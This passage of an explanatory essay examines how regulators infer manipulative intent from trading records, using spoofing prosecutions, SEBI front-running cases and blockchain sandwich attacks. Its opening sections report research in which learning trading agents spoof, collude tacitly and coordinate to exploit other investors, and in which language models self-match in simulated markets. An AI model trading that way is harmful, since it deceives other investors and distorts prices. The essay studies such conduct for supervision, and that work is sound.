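| The same agent, with less reward for profits from spoofing | $19,987 | 0.072 |

The score comes from Byrd's detector, so it measures how closely an agent's orders resemble those of the hand-written spoofer. The agent that could take every action made most of its money from the fast traders, who took its bids as a sign of demand. For the last row, Byrd multiplied the reward from each profitable sale by one minus the spoofing score, so a $1,000 profit with a score of 0.8 counted as $200. The agent then largely stopped spoofing and still made a good profit.

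The two learning agents in the third and fourth rows had the same reward function. Perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover the same objective for both, profit after costs, which wouldn't help a supervisor find the spoofer. The agents differed in the actions available to them and in what they had learned about other traders' reactions. A simple test of conduct easily distinguishes them.

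Intent is harder to define for a trading agent. American law defines spoofing by the intent to cancel an order, and CFTC guidance excludes merely reckless trading, so Byrd thinks an agent's inadvertent spoofing might not be a violation.

### Collusion without an agreement

Several programs can also harm a market together. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies speculators who trade on their knowledge of what an asset is worth.

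A simplified example shows why such speculators would gain from holding back. Suppose two of them know that a share trading at $100 is worth $112, and every 100 shares they buy raise the price by $1. If they compete, each buys 400 shares, the price rises to $108, and each earns $4 a share, or $1,600. If each buys only 300, the price rises to $106 and each earns $6 a share, or $1,800. The market is worse off because the price reflects only half of what the speculators know instead of two thirds.

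Restraint is hard to sustain because if one speculator buys 300 shares, the other can buy 450, push the price to $107.50 and earn $2,025. Economists have usually assumed that people need to communicate to sustain it. Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with Q-learning programs that could not communicate and whose only information about the past was the previous period's price and asset value. The programs still earned more than they would have under competition, in one of two ways.

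When there was little random trading and prices were relatively inefficient, the programs learned a price-trigger strategy. If the price moved too far from its expected level, they all started trading aggressively, and everyone's profit fell. In the example, a speculator who buys 450 shares gains $225 once, then loses $200 in each later round when both buy 400. A patient speculator does better by continuing to buy 300.

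When random trading was heavy, the programs could no longer tell from the price who had bought too much, so the price-trigger strategy couldn't work. They colluded anyway because of a flaw in how they learned. Aggressive trading has more variable results, and a program that tried it and had bad luck might stop using it before learning that the loss was only chance. A program that had good luck kept using the strategy, and later results averaged the luck out. Over time the programs dropped aggressive strategies and traded too cautiously. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, calls the price-trigger route "artificial intelligence" and the learning flaw "artificial stupidity". In the experiments, collusion appeared at low and high levels of random trading but not at intermediate levels.

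An outside observer might see each program buy 300 shares under either form of collusion. With price triggers, each program holds back because of how the others would respond, whereas with the learning flaw it has merely stopped trying anything else. An experimenter can tell the two apart by changing the conditions. Making the programs more patient increases collusion through price triggers but has little effect on collusion through the learning flaw, and reducing the noise strengthens price-trigger collusion but weakens the other kind. A supervisor can't change these settings in a real market, but doesn't need to know which mechanism is at work to see that prices have become less informative.

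In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the financial writer Aaron Brown (2025) rejects the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement, and the researchers say there was no agreement, communication or intent. He also asks how there can be wrongdoing without intent. He is right about the word's ordinary meaning, but his objection concerns blame, and other investors lose the same amount whatever the conduct is called. Goldstein argues that regulators, who have relied on evidence of communication or intent, may need a different approach for algorithms.

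These experiments show that collusion is possible, but they don't show that it is common. All the speculators used the same simple algorithm with the same settings, which made collusion easier. Goldstein considers the results credible for real markets because algorithms, unlike human subjects, have no information about whether they are in a laboratory. But the researchers invented the other traders and the pricing rule in the simulation, and real ones might respond differently.

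### Agents that plan ahead

The programs in the collusion study only reacted to past results. In a later paper, the same researchers let them anticipate how their actions would change the conditions they faced later, which the researchers call AI planning. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (October 2026) reports that AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy because a price has been rising and sell because it has been falling. According to Luohan Academy's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, the simulated market also contains arbitrageurs, who trade against mispricing but only within limits.

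When good news arrives, the planning programs buy together and push the price above the asset's true value. Positive-feedback investors follow, and the programs sell to them before the price falls back. Goldstein reports that the programs learn to do this without communicating, and that the simpler, reactive programs did not do it. This makes prices more volatile, so he considers it a greater threat to market stability than the earlier form of collusion.

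### Language models under the same rules

Language models now trade too, and they have far more general knowledge than a Q-learning program. Nandi and colleagues ran 1,680 sessions of 12 minutes each with two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Once a minute, the model received the order book, its open orders and its trades, and replied with new orders. Its task was either to buy 40 lots cheaply or to act as a market maker with limited inventory.

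The models triggered alerts in 15 sessions, all of them market-making sessions without a gate. Every alert was for a self-match, in which a model's order traded against one of its own earlier quotes. Without a gate, Sonnet did this in 10 of 30 sessions, and in 2 of 30 when the instructions included a one-sentence reminder about conduct. Haiku did it in 3 of 240. Neither model triggered the rules on large orders or layering.

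The self-matches look more like poor bookkeeping than an attempt to fake activity, though the alerts alone can't establish that. A human reviewer would probably ask whether the account gained anything from looking busier, and in this simulation it had no obvious reason to want to.

There were no alerts with a gate, but this is not evidence about the models, because the gates reject any order that would trade against the account's own quotes. A supervisor who compared two firms by their alert counts could conclude that an agent was well behaved when its gate was strict. The stricter gate also reduced the amount Sonnet both bought and sold by about 15%, mostly because it limited how many prices the model could quote at once.

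The sessions provide some evidence that language models with ordinary tasks don't spoof by default. But the sessions were short, and the models did not learn from their profits across sessions. Byrd's agent started to spoof only after it learned that spoofing was profitable.

### Misleading conduct in European law

European Union law comes closest to making this view a legal standard. Under the Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since 2016, an order or trade can count as manipulation if it gives false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, sets the price at an abnormal or artificial level, or is likely to do either. The regulator doesn't have to prove that the trader meant to do this, so the case against a firm running Byrd's agent would depend on whether the agent's bids misled other traders.

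The trader's reasons can still matter. She has a defence if she shows that she acted for legitimate reasons and that her conduct followed an accepted market practice recognised by a national regulator. The burden of producing evidence about her reasons therefore falls on her, the person who has it. Intent also matters in criminal cases, because a separate directive requires member states to treat manipulation as a crime at least when it is serious and intentional.

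Deciding when a signal is misleading is harder. A market maker's bid is a true signal while it stands, even if the market maker later cancels it because the index has fallen, but a spoofer's identical bid is false from the start. The difference is again whether the trader meant the order to be filled, which is close to a question about intent.

A regulator can avoid part of this problem by looking at many orders. If an account's large bids disappear just after it sells, day after day, other traders can't rely on them, whatever the explanation. This approach doesn't work for a single episode.

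Who benefits does not settle whether a trader is manipulating the market either. In one set of Nandi and colleagues' simulations, a patient, legitimate market maker gained more from the way prices responded to orders in the book than the manipulative schedules did. A rule against benefiting from one's own effect on the price would also punish that market maker.

### Harmful conduct that nobody has listed

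Rules can only catch conduct that somebody has thought to describe, and they can miss even that. Nandi and colleagues found that an automated search could produce manipulative trading that their rules missed, although their detector, trained on similar trading, flagged it. Conduct that nobody has described is a more serious problem, because a supervisor doesn't know what to look for or which examples to train a detector on.

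The spoofing rules cover orders that an account placed and then cancelled, so they would miss collusion through restraint. When a speculator buys 300 shares instead of 400, the other 100 leave no trace in the record, and the order for 300 is genuine and trades in full. The planning programs would be almost as hard to catch, because they also buy and sell openly. Somebody who looked at one account at a time would see a trader who bought on good news and later took a profit.

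Once supervisors recognise a new form of harm, they can write new rules or sometimes change the market instead. Tao and colleagues describe how the Korean exchange stopped publishing the total quantity waiting on each side of its order book in 2002, to discourage traders from inflating it with false orders. But the harm may go on for years before anybody notices it.

Detectors that search for unusual behaviour can work without a list of offences, but only if most traders behave well, so that bad conduct stands out. Gizmodo's *Autonomous AI Could Wreak Havoc on Stock Market, Bank of England Warns* describes a concern that firms relying on a few AI models could converge on similar strategies. If those strategies included restraint in competing, collusion would be normal and the detector would flag an honest competitor.

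Dou and colleagues could recognise collusion because they had built the market, so they knew what information every speculator had and could calculate how much each would have bought under competition. A supervisor would have to estimate from the record what a trader knew and how a competing profit-seeker would have used that information. For this kind of harm, supervisors can't leave the objective entirely open, because they need a model of a profit-seeking trader to know which trades are missing.

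## The view that intent must be proved from inside evidence

A supervisor can recognise collusion only by assuming that traders want profit. American spoofing law makes the trader's purpose part of the offence, so an accuser has to prove it. Lawyers who defend traders often argue that a transaction record can raise suspicion but can't establish guilt without inside evidence, such as code, messages or testimony. In the first criminal spoofing trial in the United States, in 2015, a jury convicted Michael Coscia after hearing from the man who had written his trading program. In the second, in 2018, the prosecution had no such program to show, and the jury acquitted Andre Flotron.

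### Intent at the moment of placing an order

Congress banned spoofing in the futures markets in 2010, defining it as placing a buy or sell order "with the intent to cancel" it before it trades. A knowing violation carries up to ten years in prison. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, the futures regulator, the CFTC, previously had to prove four things in a manipulation case: that the trader could influence the price, that she meant to, that the price was artificial, and that she caused it. For spoofing, the intent to cancel is now enough. Market data can help show that a price was artificial, but they are only indirect evidence of intent.

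In *United States v. Coscia* (2017), the Seventh Circuit became the first federal appeals court to rule on the spoofing ban. It held that a trader must have intended to cancel the order when placing it. The CFTC applies the same test in civil cases, according to 2013 guidance quoted in *U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Oystacher et al*.

The timing matters because an honest trader and a spoofer can post and cancel identical bids. If someone sold to them before they cancelled, the honest trader would be pleased and the spoofer annoyed, but their records would still match.

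The law also has to separate spoofing from orders with cancellation built in. A fill-or-kill order, for example, either trades in full immediately or is cancelled. The Seventh Circuit reasoned that such orders are legal because the trader wants them to trade if the conditions are right, whereas a spoofer never wants the spoof orders to trade.

Two former JPMorgan metals traders, Gregg Smith and Michael Nowak, tried to use this distinction by arguing that the evidence showed at most a plan to cancel their large orders if their orders on the other side traded. The Seventh Circuit replied in *United States v. Gregg Smith* (2025) that a spoofer would naturally wait for those orders to trade before cancelling. The court's test was whether the traders meant to trade on the large orders or to use them to move the price. That test concerns a trader's objective, whereas a plan for when to cancel is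 part of her policy.

A trader can also break the law without producing the usual pattern of a small order on one side and a large one on the other. Mark's *Spoofing and Layering* describes a 2018 settlement in which Mizuho Bank paid $250,000 because a trader had placed spoof orders to test how the market would react. The CFTC did not allege that he had any genuine order on the other side. The fast traders Clark-Joseph studied also tested the market, but with small orders that traded, which the spoofing ban doesn't cover.

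### What Coscia's record showed

Coscia used his program for about ten weeks in 2011. In one round of copper trading, he offered five contracts at 32755, in the exchange's notation, which was above the market price. The program then posted large buy orders at 32740, 32745 and 32750. These orders made demand appear to be rising, and his five contracts sold. He then bid 32750 to buy five contracts back, while the program offered 184 contracts at 32770 and then 32765. He bought the five contracts, and the program cancelled the large offers. The round took about two thirds of a second and earned him the smallest possible price step on each of the five contracts. He repeated the process tens of thousands of times and made $1.4 million.

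The prosecution compared his large orders with his small ones, and his trading with other people's.

| Measure | Coscia | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Share of orders that traded, Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 0.08% of large orders | 35.61% of his own small orders |
| Share of large orders open for more than a second | 0.57% | 65% for other high-frequency traders |
| Order-to-trade ratio | 1,592% | 91% to 264% for other traders |

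The order-to-trade ratio is the average size of a trader's orders divided by the average size of her trades. Coscia's average order was about 16 times as large as his average trade.

The most informative figure is that Coscia's small orders were about 445 times as likely to trade as his large ones. His lawyers pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, so a high cancellation rate proves little. But a general habit of cancelling should affect large and small orders alike. A compliance director from another exchange where Coscia used the program testified that traders normally place orders of roughly one size, with one cancellation rate. An honest trader's large orders might trade less often if she posted them further from the market price, but that would hardly explain such a large gap.

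### The decoy

The inside evidence came mainly from Jeremiah Park, who designed the software. He testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and that the large orders would "pump" the market. Park took this to mean that Coscia wanted other traders' algorithms to react. The program cancelled the large orders after a set time (usually measured in milliseconds), when a large order had partly traded, or when the small orders had traded completely.

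An observer with a detailed audit trail could probably have worked out these settings, because large orders would keep disappearing at the same age or just after a partial trade. The code removes any doubt that the rule existed before each order was placed, which matters because the law judges intent at the time of placement. But the code describes only what the program did. Coscia's request for a decoy explained why he wanted the program to do it, which an order record can't show.

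Inside evidence of intent may not exist for a program that learns. Byrd's simulated agent learned from its own profits when to cancel its orders. An investigator who read its code would have found a reward for profit but no instruction to place decoy orders.

### Would the figures have been enough?

The Seventh Circuit listed six pieces of evidence that Coscia intended to cancel his orders, four from trading data and two from Park's testimony. The judges wrote that "no single piece of evidence necessarily establishes spoofing" and upheld the conviction on the combined evidence, so they did not have to decide whether the trading data alone would have been enough. Davis Polk's *Spoofing Rule Governing Commodities Trading Survives Constitutional Vagueness Challenge* likewise treats the program's design and Park's testimony separately from the trading record.

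The figures alone would probably have supplied most of the proof for the spoofing charge. A trader who wanted his large orders filled would not have cancelled nearly all of them within a second, hundreds of thousands of times. That speed also makes it implausible that the defendant kept changing his mind.

The figures would have been weaker evidence on the separate charge of commodities fraud, which requires an intent to deceive. Coscia told the CFTC that he had noticed more trading when one side of the order book was larger than the other, and had built a program to create lopsided markets. That account fits the figures as well as the prosecution's does. He also insisted that his orders were real because anyone could have traded against them while they were open. Park's testimony about decoys and pumping made it much harder to believe that Coscia did not mean to mislead anyone.

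Coscia was also an extreme case. Cleary Gottlieb asks whether an order-to-trade ratio of 500% would be suspicious too, and finds no answer in the ruling. The firm adds that some lawful algorithms are designed to avoid trading. At the hearing, one judge worried about punishing a trader "for being the first to build a better mousetrap". An unusual record could come from a new kind of fraud or honest business. Inside evidence is most useful for telling them apart when the figures are less extreme than Coscia's.

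### The acquittal of Andre Flotron

Flotron had traded precious metals futures at the Swiss bank UBS and entered his orders by hand. The government's case relied mostly on his trading data and the testimony of two former colleagues, according to *GT Secures Spoofing Acquittal in Flotron*, an account by Greenberg Traurig, the firm that defended him. One colleague said Flotron had trained him to spoof.

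*Breaking Down The 2nd Criminal Spoofing Trial* (Histed, Martinez and Bond, 2018) describes the arguments at Flotron's trial. Prosecutors showed the jury several hundred episodes in which Flotron placed a small order, placed a much larger one on the other side, and cancelled the larger one seconds after at least part of the small one had traded. "The pattern speaks for itself," one of them said. The defence called this "prosecution by statistics" and accused the government of picking a few hundred trades out of hundreds of thousands. It also attacked the two witnesses, whom the government had promised not to prosecute.

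The jury acquitted Flotron after about four hours. He faced a single count of conspiracy to commit commodities fraud, according to Law360's *Ex-UBS Trader Acquitted Of Spoofing Scheme* (2018). The judge had already dismissed three counts of spoofing and three of fraud because the government had brought them in the wrong district. The jurors therefore had to decide whether Flotron had agreed with someone to commit fraud, not whether he had spoofed. They may have thought he spoofed alone. His lawyer stressed that neither former colleague had testified to an agreement.

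The acquittal is therefore weaker evidence against using trading data to prove intent than it first appears. Histed and colleagues still consider it "highly doubtful" that the government can win a trial with statistics and trading patterns alone. Their opinion carries some weight because Histed, as a prosecutor, supervised the investigation of Coscia.

In February 2019 a federal judge issued a civil order against Flotron, finding that between 2008 and 2013 he had placed large trading orders that he intended to cancel (CFTC, 2019). He had to pay $100,000 and stop trading for a year. But Flotron had consented to the court's order, so nobody tested the evidence at a civil trial.

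### Choosing the episodes

An honest trader who trades a lot could produce a few hundred suspicious episodes. Suppose she places 300,000 small orders over five years. If one in every 1,000 happens to trade shortly before she cancels a large order on the other side, she will produce 300 episodes like those in the charts.

A prosecutor answered the point about Flotron's other trades by saying, "Those are the days you walk into a bank and don't rob it." This would be a good answer if each episode were clearly a crime, but a single cancelled order is ambiguous. Because the prosecution relied on repetition to show intent, the jury needed to know how often the pattern appeared and how often an honest trader would produce it.

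Selection can also create a contrast between large and small orders. Suppose half of a trader's large orders and half of her small ones trade, independently of each other. In a quarter of cases, the small order trades and the large one does not. An analyst who collected only those cases would report that all the small orders traded and none of the large ones did.

At Smith and Nowak's trial, a finance expert presented 100 episodes. The fill rate, or share of contracts traded, was 0.18% for Smith's alleged spoof orders and 79.11% for his genuine orders. Nowak's rates were 0.22% and 90.11%. The Seventh Circuit noted that their broader trading followed the same pattern. That is better evidence because it doesn't depend on which episodes were chosen. An analyst can avoid selecting only favourable episodes by defining an episode in advance, applying the definition to all of a trader's orders,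 and reporting how often episodes occur. Coscia's fill rates came from thousands of orders, so the defence could not easily attribute them to the choice of a few episodes.

### Choosing a comparison

The same record can look innocent or guilty depending on whose trading an expert compares it with. One of Flotron's experts compared him with Mike Chan, a former colleague who testified for the government. Chan had cancelled large orders at twice Flotron's rate, and Flotron had been much more successful at getting his large orders filled. This helped the defence, but a trader can be spoofing even if he does it less often than a colleague. A more useful comparison would have been with honest traders who traded the same metals by hand and had similar clients.

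The prosecution's comparison in Coscia's case was better because it used other fast traders, but it still could not show that every trader with an unusual record is dishonest. A trader with a unique strategy has no close comparison group, so the observer has to judge whether the strategy would make sense if the trader wanted her large orders to be filled.

### Standards of proof

In an American civil case, the regulator generally has to show that its allegation is more likely true than not. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Courts don't attach a number to that standard, but 95% can serve as an illustration.

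In the earlier surveillance example, only about 1% of alerts were correct. For 95% of them to be correct, an alert would have to be about 190,000 times as likely on a manipulative day as on a legitimate one.

Independent inside evidence can close much of this gap. Suppose the trading record makes it 60% likely that a trader spoofed, which is enough for a civil case but not a criminal one. A former colleague then testifies that she explained the scheme. If that testimony is 20 times as likely if she is guilty as if she is innocent, the probability rises to about 97%. If the colleague has made a deal with prosecutors and the testimony is only three times as likely, the probability rises only to about 82%. Flotron's lawyers therefore had good reason to attack the witnesses as well as the charts.

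A witness adds less when he only interprets the same trades. Three former colleagues testified against Smith and Nowak, partly about what they had seen and heard and partly about how they interpreted charts of the trading. Their interpretations of the charts were not independent of the trading record.

### When courts infer intent from a pattern

Taken literally, the view that only inside evidence can prove intent misstates American law. In 2017 the Seventh Circuit accepted that direct evidence of a defendant's mental state is usually difficult or impossible to obtain, and allowed juries to infer intent from circumstances. It repeated this in August 2025 when it upheld the convictions of Smith and Nowak, who had objected that the evidence against them was circumstantial and equally consistent with innocence. The court answered that a jury need not believe an innocent explanation merely because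 one exists.

These rulings are little guide to how a transaction record alone would fare. An appeals court asks only whether any rational jury could have convicted, a hurdle the Seventh Circuit calls "nearly insurmountable" for a defendant. The jury in this case had also heard a great deal of inside evidence. One colleague recalled Smith complaining when other traders hit orders he had meant to cancel, and another had seen him throw his glasses at the screen when a spoof order traded. Such reactions show what a trader wanted in a way that the completed trade cannot. The evidence also included chat messages about the orders the two men really wanted to trade. Even so, the jury reported a deadlock after a week. It later convicted them of spoofing and fraud but acquitted them of conspiracy.

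A British ruling from July 2025 is a stronger reply. The Upper Tribunal, which hears challenges to Financial Conduct Authority decisions, ruled against three Mizuho bond traders who had traded Italian bond futures in the summer of 2016. Clifford Chance's *Upper Tribunal decision in Urra, Lopez & Sheth v FCA* (2025) reports penalties of £223,400, £100,000 and £57,600 and bans for all three, and describes such a detailed examination of spoofing allegations as rare. *Tribunal upholds spoofing decision despite no ‘smoking gun’* concludes that trading patterns alone can be enough for a British regulator, even without direct evidence that the traders colluded.

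This was a regulatory case under a British rule much like the European ban on misleading signals, and breaches of that rule are easier to prove than an American crime. But purpose still mattered. Linklaters' *Upper Tribunal turns trader in its latest landmark spoofing case* opens its discussion with the words "It's all about intention".

American cases in 2026 have not settled how much a transaction record alone can prove about intent. In May the CFTC fined a former head of a bank's interest-rate trading desk $200,000 for allegedly spoofing about 50 times in 2019. According to Orrick's *CFTC fines trader $200K for alleged ‘spoofing’ in Treasury futures market* (2026), his alleged spoof orders were mainly in one Treasury futures contract, while the positions that benefited were in related futures and Treasury bonds. Someone watching only that contract would have missed the motive. He settled,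 so no court ruled on whether 50 occasions over nine months were enough to prove intent.

In June the Justice Department and the SEC brought parallel actions against a trader named Wang. The SEC alleged manipulation of more than 150 thinly traded certificates that represent foreign shares. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell highlights the case's "unusually candid evidence of intent and concealment", which suggests that investigators rarely find such clear evidence.

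Inside evidence can also help an honest trader. Davis Polk advises firms to write down the purpose of each strategy as early as possible, and especially why an algorithm cancels orders when it does. A note written before the trades could support an innocent explanation that the record alone leaves in doubt, and it would be much more convincing than one written after an investigator's first call.

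## Can the record show what a trader knew?

Lawyers in the spoofing cases argued about what a trader wanted, but in a front-running case everyone agrees that the trader wanted a profit, and the dispute is over whether she knew of somebody else's order. A transaction record doesn't show what she knew, so investigators must infer it, mainly from timing. If an account keeps buying shortly before a client's large purchases, its owner may have learned about them in advance.

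Front-running works because large orders move prices. Suppose a broker's employee learns that a fund is about to buy 500,000 shares. She first buys 100,000 shares at 97 rupees through a friend's account. The fund is willing to pay 100 rupees, so she sells her shares to it at that price and makes 300,000 rupees. The fund may pay more because she has already taken some of the cheaper shares. The figures come from the National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of extended front running by Rohit Salgaocar* (2025), a circular that reproduces a ruling by the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's market regulator.

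### Matching an account to a client

Investigators need a record that identifies accounts, and they need to know when the client placed each order. For each large client order, they look for accounts that traded the same share in the same direction shortly before, then traded the other way while the client's order was executing. SEBI calls this pattern buy-buy-sell when the account buys, the client buys, and the account sells. If the client is selling, the pattern is sell-sell-buy. Investigators then work out how much of the account's closing trade was with the client and how often the pattern recurs.

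Such a search can begin with an automated alert, as in SEBI's *Interim Order cum Show Cause Notice in the matter of front-running*, which concerns trading ahead of the insurer PNB MetLife. The Week's *SEBI busts front-running racket* (2025) reports 328 suspicious instances over 424 trading days in another Indian case. In 221 of them, the traders closed their positions within five minutes of the client's trades.

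Such a count, like the episodes at Flotron's trial, means little unless we know how often the same pattern appears in honest accounts. In SEBI's *Order in respect of Front Running of Trades of Big Client*, a 2026 case, the accused traders objected that they had not received the order and trade log for the client and the entire market. Whatever the legal merits of that objection, a defendant needs that log to show that the pattern is common.

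### Forty-five out of fifty

Suppose a client places 50 large orders, and an account trades the same share shortly before each one. It is on the right side 45 times, buying before the client buys or selling before the client sells. If the account knew nothing and each trade were like a coin toss, the probability of doing at least this well would be

[C(50,45) + C(50,46) + … + C(50,50)] ÷ 2⁵⁰ = 2,369,936 ÷ 1,125,899,906,842,624,

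where C(50,45) is the number of ways to choose which 45 trades are right. This is about 2 in a billion.

That figure is correct if investigators had a reason to test this account and tested no others. If they compared 100,000 accounts with 1,000 clients, they made 100 million comparisons and should expect about 0.2 matches this good by luck. The chance that at least one innocent account would produce such a match is then roughly 19%. Trying several definitions of "shortly before" raises the chance further.

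Real cases often involve fewer trades. MSEI's *Order in the matter of Front-Running by Mr. Mandar Ulhas Bhatkar* describes an account that made intraday trades in 24 instances in common with a client and profited in 20. If each instance had a 50% chance of profit, an account would do this well by luck about once in 1,300 tries. Among 10,000 accounts with 24 such trades each, about eight would do as well by luck. But if a personal connection to somebody who knew the client's orders led investigators to the account, they tested only one account and don't need to correct for the number tested.

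The coin-toss calculation also assumes that the 50 trades are independent. A fund that wants a large holding may buy once a day for a week, so 50 trades might represent only ten decisions. If nine of those ten decisions were correct, 45 of the trades would be too. Luck would produce nine or more correct decisions out of ten about once in 93 tries.

Shared signals weaken the evidence too. The account's trader and the client might both buy shares that have recently risen, or read the same analyst. If this made them agree 80% of the time, the account would have about a 5% chance of being on the right side at least 45 times.

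| What the investigator assumes | Chance that an innocent account does this well |
|---|---|
| 50 independent coin tosses, one account tested | 2 in a billion |
| The same, but the best of 100 million comparisons | 19% |
| Ten independent decisions, each producing five orders | 1 in 93 |
| Shared signals that produce 80% agreement | 1 in 21 |

None of these is the probability that the account is innocent, which also depends on how common front-running is.

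An investigator can test for shared signals by looking at orders the suspect could not have learned about. If a client uses several brokers and the suspected leak is at one of them, an account that follows the same signals as the client should match the client's orders at every broker, while an account with leaked information should match them much more closely at the broker with the leak. The timing of the suspect's sales also helps, because somebody who bought on an analyst's advice has no particular reason to sell within five minutes of the client's trade.

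The fact that the account always trades first is weaker evidence of what the trader knew, because a fast trader who reacts to the same news as a slow pension fund will also be first every time.

### The case against Ketan Parekh

In January 2025 SEBI issued an interim order against Ketan Parekh, a trader it had barred from the markets in 2003 for 14 years, and Rohit Salgaocar, a Singapore-based intermediary. SEBI alleged that they had used advance knowledge of a large American fund manager's orders. Tiwari (2026), in *Ketan Parekh's bid to cross-examine Capital Group traders rejected by SAT*, identifies the fund manager's traders as employees of Capital Group.

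According to SEBI, the client's traders consulted Salgaocar because he could find sellers for the shares they wanted. He told Parekh what they were planning, and Parekh sent instructions to people who controlled six trading accounts. SEBI gives an example from 5 April 2023 involving shares in Titan, a jewellery and watch company.

| Time | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 08:41 | The client's trader tells Salgaocar about a plan to buy roughly $20 million of Titan | Bloomberg chat |
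| About 09:16 | A number that SEBI attributes to Parekh tells a group to buy Titan | WhatsApp |
| 09:20:08 to 09:25:59 | One of the accounts buys 76,000 shares at an average of 2,568.81 rupees | Record |
| 09:25:40 | Salgaocar offers the client 100,000 shares | Bloomberg chat |
| About 09:27 | The same number tells the group to sell 100,000 shares at 2,570 rupees | WhatsApp |
| 09:27:49 | The account starts placing its sell orders | Record |
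| 09:27:54 | The client's first buy order arrives | Record |

The account sold 98,174 shares, and 87,041 of them went to the client. Its first sell order arrived five seconds before the client's buy order, so it can't have been a reaction to that order.

The record alone does not rule out an innocent explanation of the sale. The client had asked Salgaocar to find sellers, and a seller he had found would naturally trade at the agreed price and time. The purchases a few minutes earlier are more suspicious, because they suggest that the account did not already have the shares to sell. But a dealer who openly promises a client 100,000 shares might also buy some of them first.

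The chats make that explanation harder to accept. On 8 December 2021, Salgaocar offered the client 500,000 shares in the engineering company L&T and wrote that the seller was a corporate treasury. The trading log shows that two of the accounts supplied 457,495 of those shares, after buying 361,905 that morning. If SEBI has identified the accounts correctly, Salgaocar misled the client about who was selling, and SEBI needed both the chat and the log to show it.

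### What the counts add

SEBI also compiled statistics for each account, but they are a poor basis for a coincidence test. The broker Salasar's account, for example, traded the same share as the client within the day in 340 instances. SEBI attributed an instance to inside knowledge only if the account made at least one rupee and somebody in the group had traded with the client. This left 218 instances, which made a total of 124.1 million rupees. All 340 made 104.7 million, so the 122 that SEBI left out lost 19.4 million overall. Leaving out losses may be reasonable for calculating unlawful gains, but it would make any trader look well informed.

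A fair test would use all 340 trades, of which at least 218, or 64%, made a profit. If each trade had a 50% chance of making a profit, a result at least this good would occur less than once in a million tries. But if an ordinary day trader with this account's habits made a profit 60% of the time, the probability would be about 7%. The conclusion therefore depends on the account's normal success rate, which an investigator could measure from its other trades.

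The size of the positions is more revealing. Salasar's average traded value was about 58 times as high in the 340 common instances as in its other day trades. It earned only 0.09% of the value traded in those instances, against 0.21% in the others, but a trader who is nearly certain of a small gain has good reason to trade large amounts. The innocent explanation is that a large buyer makes large trades possible. To choose between these explanations, an investigator would look at how much the account had bought before the client's orders became visible.

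SEBI's data also allow a rough version of the broker comparison. The client used 29 brokers. Salgaocar favoured two of them, Motilal and Nuvama, which handled about 5% and 9% of the client's trades but accounted for the most suspicious trades. If the six accounts had only shared the client's opinions, about one suspicious trade in seven should have gone through these two brokers. The comparison would be cleaner if it counted only the purchases before each order, because Salgaocar arranged the trades themselves at those two brokers.

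SEBI's wider definition of front-running covers what it calls extended patterns, as well as buy-buy-sell and sell-sell-buy. In one extended pattern, the account sells to the client without buying first, then buys the shares back when the price has fallen. Any market maker who sells to a large buyer does the same. The trade is front-running only if the trader knew about the order in advance, and the pattern can't be used to prove that.

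SEBI nevertheless wrote that the trading patterns were "themselves sufficient to prima facie hold such trades as extended front running". Prima facie means on a first look, before the defence has answered. By that standard, the claim is defensible for the best-matched trades. But the patterns could not have led SEBI to Parekh, because he gave instructions and did not trade in his own name. Investigators identified him from ten phone numbers that other people had mostly saved under names such as "Jack" and "Boss". They matched the phones' locations to his home and hotel stays, and found that someone had sent a birthday greeting to one of the numbers on his birthday.

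Salgaocar and Parekh said they talked on WhatsApp, and internet records supported this. But SEBI inferred that Salgaocar was passing on the client's plans partly because Parekh's instructions followed so soon after the client's chats.

The case was still unresolved in late 2026. SEBI had ordered the recovery of 657.7 million rupees (about $7.7 million), made up of trading profits and Salgaocar's commissions. In August, an appeals tribunal rejected Parekh's request to cross-examine two of the client's traders. According to Tiwari, the tribunal's reason was that SEBI had finished hearing the case, so Parekh could challenge only the final order, which SEBI had not yet issued. In November, a court refused to let him take a 91-day foreign holiday, citing the continuing proceedings, according to the Free Press Journal's *Ketan Parekh Denied Permission For 91-Day Foreign Trip By Special SEBI Court*.

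### Sandwich trades on public blockchains

Computer programs on Ethereum can search the public pool of pending orders for ones to exploit, whereas on a stock exchange somebody usually has to leak a client's order before others can exploit it. In a sandwich trade, a program buys just before a victim's purchase and sells just after it.

Many blockchain exchanges set prices by formula. In the simplest version, a pool holds two assets, and the product of the two quantities stays the same after each trade. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 tokens and $100,000 and charges no fees. A buyer who spends $10,000 would normally receive 90.9 tokens. If an attacker spends $10,000 first, the attacker gets those 90.9 tokens and the victim gets only 75.8. The attacker then sells the 90.9 tokens back for $11,803, a profit of $1,803. The victim can prevent this by setting a minimum number of tokens she will accept,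 but if she sets it too high, her order may fail when the price moves for other reasons.

Sandwiches are easier to find than front-running on an exchange. In *Frontrunner Jones and the Raiders of the Dark Forest* (2021), Torres, Camino and State searched Ethereum's history up to November 2020 for three transactions in the same token: an attacker's purchase, a victim's purchase and the attacker's sale. The quantities the attacker bought and sold had to be within 1% of each other. The attacker's purchase also had to offer a higher fee than the victim's transaction, and the sale had to offer the same fee as the victim's or less. Fees were useful evidence of knowledge because miners then usually put transactions with higher fees first. An attacker who offered a slightly higher fee than one pending order when buying, and no more than that order's fee when selling, had probably seen the order.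 They found almost 200,000 attacks of all types, nearly all of them sandwiches, with a total profit of $18.4 million.

*Quantifying Blockchain Extractable Value* (Qin, Zhou and Gervais, 2021) used somewhat different rules. All three transactions had to be in the same block and in the right order, the first and last had to share an address or smart contract, and the quantities could differ by up to 10%. The paper counted 750,529 sandwiches between December 2018 and August 2021, with a total profit of $174 million. These figures are higher partly because the limit on quantities was looser and partly because they cover the first half of 2021, when blockchain trading was booming.

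An attacker's two trades, equal in amount and placed on either side of a victim's trade in the same block, are very unlikely to be an accident, so neither search had to test for coincidence across many days. The observer also doesn't need to work out how the attacker learned of the victim's order, because it was public.

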